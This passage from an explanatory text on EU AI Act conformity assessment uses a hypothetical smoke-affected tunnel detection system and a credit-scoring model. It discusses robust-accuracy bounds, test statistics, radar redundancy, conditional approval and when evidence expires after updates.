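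*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* treats process controls and tests as complementary and ranks neither above the other. The same applies to the rows of this table. A proof about small pixel changes, however rigorous, cannot make up for a missing smoke test.

### Bracketing robust accuracy

Attacks and certificates combine well because an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose an attack on an image classifier leaves 610 of 1,000 images correctly classified, and a verifier certifies 380 images as correct and stable. Robust accuracy on this set is then between 38% and 61%. The 230 images that withstood the attack but were not certified remain undecided.

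The classifier passes on this set if the threshold is 30% and fails if it is 70%. At 50%, the result depends on the undecided images. The provider could show that the classifier passes by certifying 120 of them, and an assessor could show that it fails by breaking 111. For future images from the same source, sampling error widens the range to about 35% to 64%.

The range is valid only if both results concern the same images, model and perturbations. Certificates for a smoothed model, for example, provide no minimum for the original network. If the certificates cover changes of up to 2 levels in each colour value and the attack makes changes of up to 8, the results give a minimum at 2 and a maximum at 8, but not a full range at either size. An exception is when the certificates cover larger changes than the attack. An image that stays correct under every change of up to 8 levels also stays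 correct under every change of up to 2, so certificates at 8 and an attack at 2 give a range for robust accuracy at both sizes.

An assessor can also compare the list of certified images with the list of images on which the attack succeeded. If an image is on both lists for the same perturbations, either one of the results is wrong or the results come from different models.

### Results that cannot be added

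Results on different perturbations do not combine this way. Suppose 800 of 1,000 images stay correct in glare and 700 stay correct with motion blur. The 75% average does not describe any real condition. The share that passes both tests could be anywhere from 50%, if no image fails both, to 70%, if every image that fails in glare also fails with blur. Even images that pass both separate tests could fail when glare and blur occur together, so the provider has to test the combination.

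Running many tests on one dataset has a different weakness. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the provider's clips are too easy, in which case an unsafe system passes every test. Otherwise, each test independently has a 50% chance of exposing the system. The chance that an unsafe system passes all ten tests is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 = 10.1%

More tests on the same clips can never bring this below 10%. If the provider instead runs five tests on each of two independently collected datasets, each with the same 10% chance of being too easy, the result is much better:

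(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^5)² = 1.6%

The number of tests is the same, but an unsafe system is about one-sixth as likely to pass. An assessor who sees ten passes should therefore ask how many separately collected datasets they came from.

### The tunnel results

Suppose the tunnel provider has to decide before it has run any larger paired test in smoke. All the results below come from the version it wants to sell:

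| Claim | Measured | 95% upper limit | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate in normal conditions | 2.0% | About 3.2% | 3% | Not shown |
| Rise in smoke, average of all densities | 2.5 points | 4.3 points | 3 points | Not shown |
| Rise in smoke at 50 metres' visibility | 7 points | About 12 points | 3 points | Not shown, probably false |

The baseline result is doubtful only because the clips come from 40 cameras. Allowing for this, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1.1% to 3.2%, and most of that range is acceptable. The result at 50 metres is much worse. A system that only just met the smoke claim there would have a miss rate of 5%, and would miss nine or more of 100 clips only about 6% of the time.

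Both claims specify 95% confidence, so an inconclusive result does not meet them. The provider should not sign its declaration of conformity for the full intended domain.

A tunnel owner could object that refusing the system also puts people at risk. Staff used to miss 40 incidents a year, while the software would miss about 13 even at the upper limit of 3.2%. This is a good reason to look for a version that the provider can approve soon, but it doesn't justify waiving a threshold that the provider and the owner agreed in advance.

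### Four options

| Option | Problem it could solve | Evidence needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more data | The doubtful baseline | 2,000 new clips from about 200 cameras | Delay |
| Narrow the intended purpose | The failed claim at 50 metres | About 670 matched pairs at 100 metres | No claim about the thickest smoke |
| Add a safeguard | Incidents in the thickest smoke | A test of the safeguard on incidents the cameras miss | Operator time or false closures |
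| Refuse | None | Reasons tied to each unmet claim | Staff continue to miss more incidents |

More data helps only where the measured value already meets the threshold, as it does for the baseline. The figure of 200 cameras assumes that the provider planned for a second attempt at 97.5% confidence and that the miss rate stays at 2%. At 50 metres, more clips would probably confirm the failure.

Narrowing the intended purpose to smoke that leaves at least 100 metres of visibility makes the smoke claim easier to prove. The measured rise at that density is 2 points, which is 1 point below the limit, while the average across all densities is only half a point below. If the two recordings give different results in 2.5% of pairs, about 670 pairs are enough, compared with 3,200 for a rise of 2.5 points. The existing 100 clips at that density are far too few. The drawback is that a fire can fill a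 tunnel with thicker smoke within minutes, and changing the instructions does not protect the people inside.

The provider therefore also needs a safeguard, but automatic handover to an operator could make the system worse. Operators in the handover trial closed the lane in time in 30 of 40 cases. If the software handed over every incident at 50 metres and stopped acting itself, operators would be late in about 25% of cases, whereas the cameras miss 9%.

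The software should instead keep working while the operator watches. If their failures are independent, both fail in 0.09 × 0.25, or about 2.3% of cases, and the smoke claim looks achievable. But the operator sees the same smoky video, so the failures may not be independent. In the worst case, all ten late responses in the trial were among the 15 incidents that the cameras would also have missed. Operators would then catch only a third of the cameras' misses, and the combined miss rate would be 6%, a rise of 4 points. The provider has to report the operators' success rate on the incidents that the cameras would miss.

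Closing the lane automatically whenever visibility falls below 100 metres avoids the wait for an operator. An incident then goes undetected only if both the cameras and the smoke detector fail. In very thick smoke, the detector failed in 6 of 300 clips, which puts an upper limit of 3.9% on its failure rate. If it did equally well between 50 and 100 metres, the miss rate there would be at most 3.9%, even if the cameras missed every incident that the detector failed to cover. That is 1.9 percentage points above the measured miss rate in normal conditions. But if the detector gives a false warning 1% of the time, it would close the lane unnecessarily for about 88 hours a year, which could breach the separate limit on false closures.

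The best plan is probably to collect more baseline data, limit normal operation to smoke that leaves at least 100 metres of visibility, and close the lane automatically in thicker smoke. If the system fails any of the tests, the provider should not release it.

### Approval with conditions

The plan is in effect a conditional approval. Under the European Commission's text of Annex VII, a notified body's certificate must state any conditions for its validity. The tunnel provider uses internal control, so it will not receive such a certificate, but it can write the conditions into the intended purpose and the instructions for use. Nolte and colleagues note that deployers, here the tunnel's owners, must take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions.

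Each condition should specify a check and what happens if it fails:

| Condition | Check | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The radar catches at least 11 of 12 incidents that the cameras miss | Regular test by the owner | Extra staff watch the tunnel |
| Visibility is at least 100 metres | Continuous measurement | The lane closes |
| The alarm cut-off matches the tested setting | File fingerprint at each service | The provider restores the setting and reviews the logs |
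| The system works at the new site | Site test before it goes live | The owner does not switch it on |

A promise to finish the smoke test within a year would not be a valid condition, because the system has to meet Article 15 when it goes on sale. A vague condition is also of little use. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) recommends that providers state the intended purpose in more precise, testable terms. For example, a provider could specify "at least 100 metres of visibility" instead of "light smoke".

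The site test addresses another problem that Ferrario raises. The Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when two installations count as the same system, so it is unclear when evidence from one carries over to the other. He proposes treating them as the same if they have the same function and the same requirements for working properly, and perform equally well against those requirements. Under this criterion, two tunnels with identical software may still need separate evidence, because their miss rates may differ.

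### "Appropriate" without a useful certificate

No verifier can currently certify the tunnel's image network against every possible printed panel. In simulation, two attack algorithms with full access to the network hid the lorry in 175 of the 490 clips where the system had detected it. The red team's 200 unsuccessful panels are more encouraging, but they cannot count as a pass because the provider had set no maximum success rate for attacks.

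As Nolte and colleagues read it, Article 15(5) does not require complete resistance to attack. Requiring proof that a safety system resists attack before it can be sold would also rule out nearly every large neural network. But when the state of the art offers no useful certificate, using the field's best method is not always enough, because that method may still leave an unacceptable risk.

Articles 8 and 9 are best treated separately. Under Article 8, a provider can be excused for not having a certificate if no practical verifier exists, but the remaining risk must still be acceptable under Article 9. A provider that cannot reduce the risk with a better model has to reduce it with measures outside the model, restrict the system's use, or not release it.

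### Redundancy around a fragile model

Because Article 15(4) allows redundancy, a fragile model can be part of a compliant system. The cameras' 3% threshold already depends on the radar.

The more fragile the model is, the more reliable the backup has to be. If the cameras missed 12% of incidents, or 48 a year, the radar would miss four of them instead of one. To miss only one, it would have to catch 47 of the 48. If the cameras detected nothing, the radar would have to catch 399 of 400. The evidence would then be entirely about the radar, and the tunnel might not need the cameras.

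Redundancy also does not excuse a provider from making easy improvements to the model. The system must be "as resilient as possible", so if retraining with more night-time clips would halve the misses with little effort, the provider should do it even if the radar is good.

Paragraph 5 has no similar sentence about redundancy, but it calls for measures to detect and respond to attacks, and a separate sensor can do both. A printed panel does not affect radar. If the radar still detects 11 of 12 stopped lorries, an attacker with a working panel gets past both sensors about one time in twelve, and after a failed attempt the operators will probably be looking for the lorry. But the 11 in 12 figure comes from accidental misses, and an attacker could jam the radar or choose a spot where it is weak. The red team therefore has to attack the cameras and the radar together before the provider can rely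 on the radar under paragraph 5.

### A credit-scoring model

Credit scoring, which the European Commission also lists as high-risk, needs a very different mix of evidence. A hypothetical lender's model uses a modest number of decision trees and 20 facts about each applicant, such as income, debts and years in a job. Like the tunnel system, the model follows internal control.

Here, the provider can define realistic input changes exactly, such as an error of up to 5% in reported income. For a model this small, a complete verifier may settle every case. Suppose it proves that the decision stays the same for 9,300 of 10,000 past applications and finds a counterexample for each of the other 700. The minimum and maximum share of stable decisions are then both 93%, and no better attack can change that figure. The proof covers both honest mistakes and deliberate exaggeration, so it supports paragraphs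 4 and 5. The lender can also send borderline applications to staff. The provider may also be able to prove a global property, such as that higher debts never improve an applicant's score.

These proofs provide almost no evidence about how the model performs when the economy changes, which is its main weakness. Suppose applicants with steady jobs at a car factory have a 2% chance of default, and the chance rises to 10% when the factory announces redundancies. Nothing in their applications has changed, so the model gives them the same score, which is now wrong even though every certificate is still valid.

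The best available test is to train the model on earlier years and test it on later ones, including a recession. But even 100,000 loans from one recession show only how the model performs in that recession. If the model passed in two recessions, and both were independent samples from the same population as future ones, the zero-failure formula would still give an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/2), or 78%, on its chance of failing in the next. No lender can get data from enough recessions to lower this limit to a useful level.

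Outcomes are also missing for the people the model may harm most. Applicants the lender wrongly refuses never get the chance to repay, so these mistakes do not appear in the data. The lender could estimate how often this happens by lending to a small random sample of the applicants the model would refuse, but it would have to accept some losses. Defaults also take months to appear, so a monitoring system that relies on them will react late.

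For these reasons, approval of the credit model should depend more on monitoring than on the initial test. The provider could specify that staff take over decisions if early missed payments or local unemployment move outside the range it tested. It should also keep its recession data. For neural networks that continue to learn, ISO's draft requires tests on both the previous and the updated data. The same rule would make sense for decision trees, because a model that the lender retrains every month during a boom could gradually lose what it learned about recessions.

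### When evidence expires

Evidence describes a particular version of a system in particular conditions, and different changes invalidate different parts of it:

| Change | What expires | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Test results and certificates for the model | Repeat the held-out, smoke and attack tests, and run the verifier again |
| New hardware or lower numerical precision | Certificates, and test results until the provider has checked them | Run the verifier again and compare test results clip by clip |
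| Different lamps, traffic or economic conditions | Held-out and shift results | Test fresh data against the same thresholds |
| A stronger published attack | Attack results | Attack the system again |
| A change to a backup | The threshold itself | Recalculate the threshold and compare the old results with it |

The last row is easy to overlook because the AI system has not changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, gives a similar example from a hospital. One system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to suggest anaesthetic doses and to set alarm levels. After a routine update to the first, the other two can receive scores outside the range on which their providers validated them. In the tunnel, an update that cut the radar's success rate from 11 in 12 to 5 in 6 would halve the cameras' permitted miss rate,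 and a camera system with a 2% miss rate would then exceed the limit.

A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43* text. According to CERRE, this is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples, and its wording is broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance. A tunnel owner that makes a substantial modification, for example by retraining the network on its own footage, becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

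Routine retraining is the hardest case to classify. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. The definition of a substantial modification is less restrictive, because it excludes any change that the provider foresaw or planned. In CERRE's hospital example, an update covered by a change plan would probably not count as substantial. The tunnel provider could therefore write into its first assessment that it will retrain the network every six months on similar clips, and release each version only if it passes the same tests. A plan that only allowed "improvements to the model" should not qualify, because the provider could then avoid reassessment without committing to any test. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

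In a new assessment, providers do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's guide to EU product law, for this rule. After retraining, the tunnel provider can reuse its test of the lane signals but not its smoke test.

Ferrario describes a hospital triage system that its provider retrained for about a month after a disease outbreak. The system's accuracy stayed stable and the provider insisted it was the same system, but many clinicians believed it was substantially different. Under Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same only if its function, requirements and level of performance against those requirements all stay the same. Taken literally, this is too strict for a legal trigger, since a tunnel system whose miss rate fell from 2% to 1% would count as a new system. The criterion is more useful as a list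 of things to check after each update.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates raises the tunnel system's miss rate by 0.2 percentage points, no single update looks important, but together they double the rate from 2% to 4%. The provider should therefore compare each new version with the version it originally assessed as well as the previous one. The monitoring plan in the technical documentation is the natural place for this rule. Under the European Union's Digital Omnibus, the Commission must publish guidance and a template for such plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for the tunnel system.
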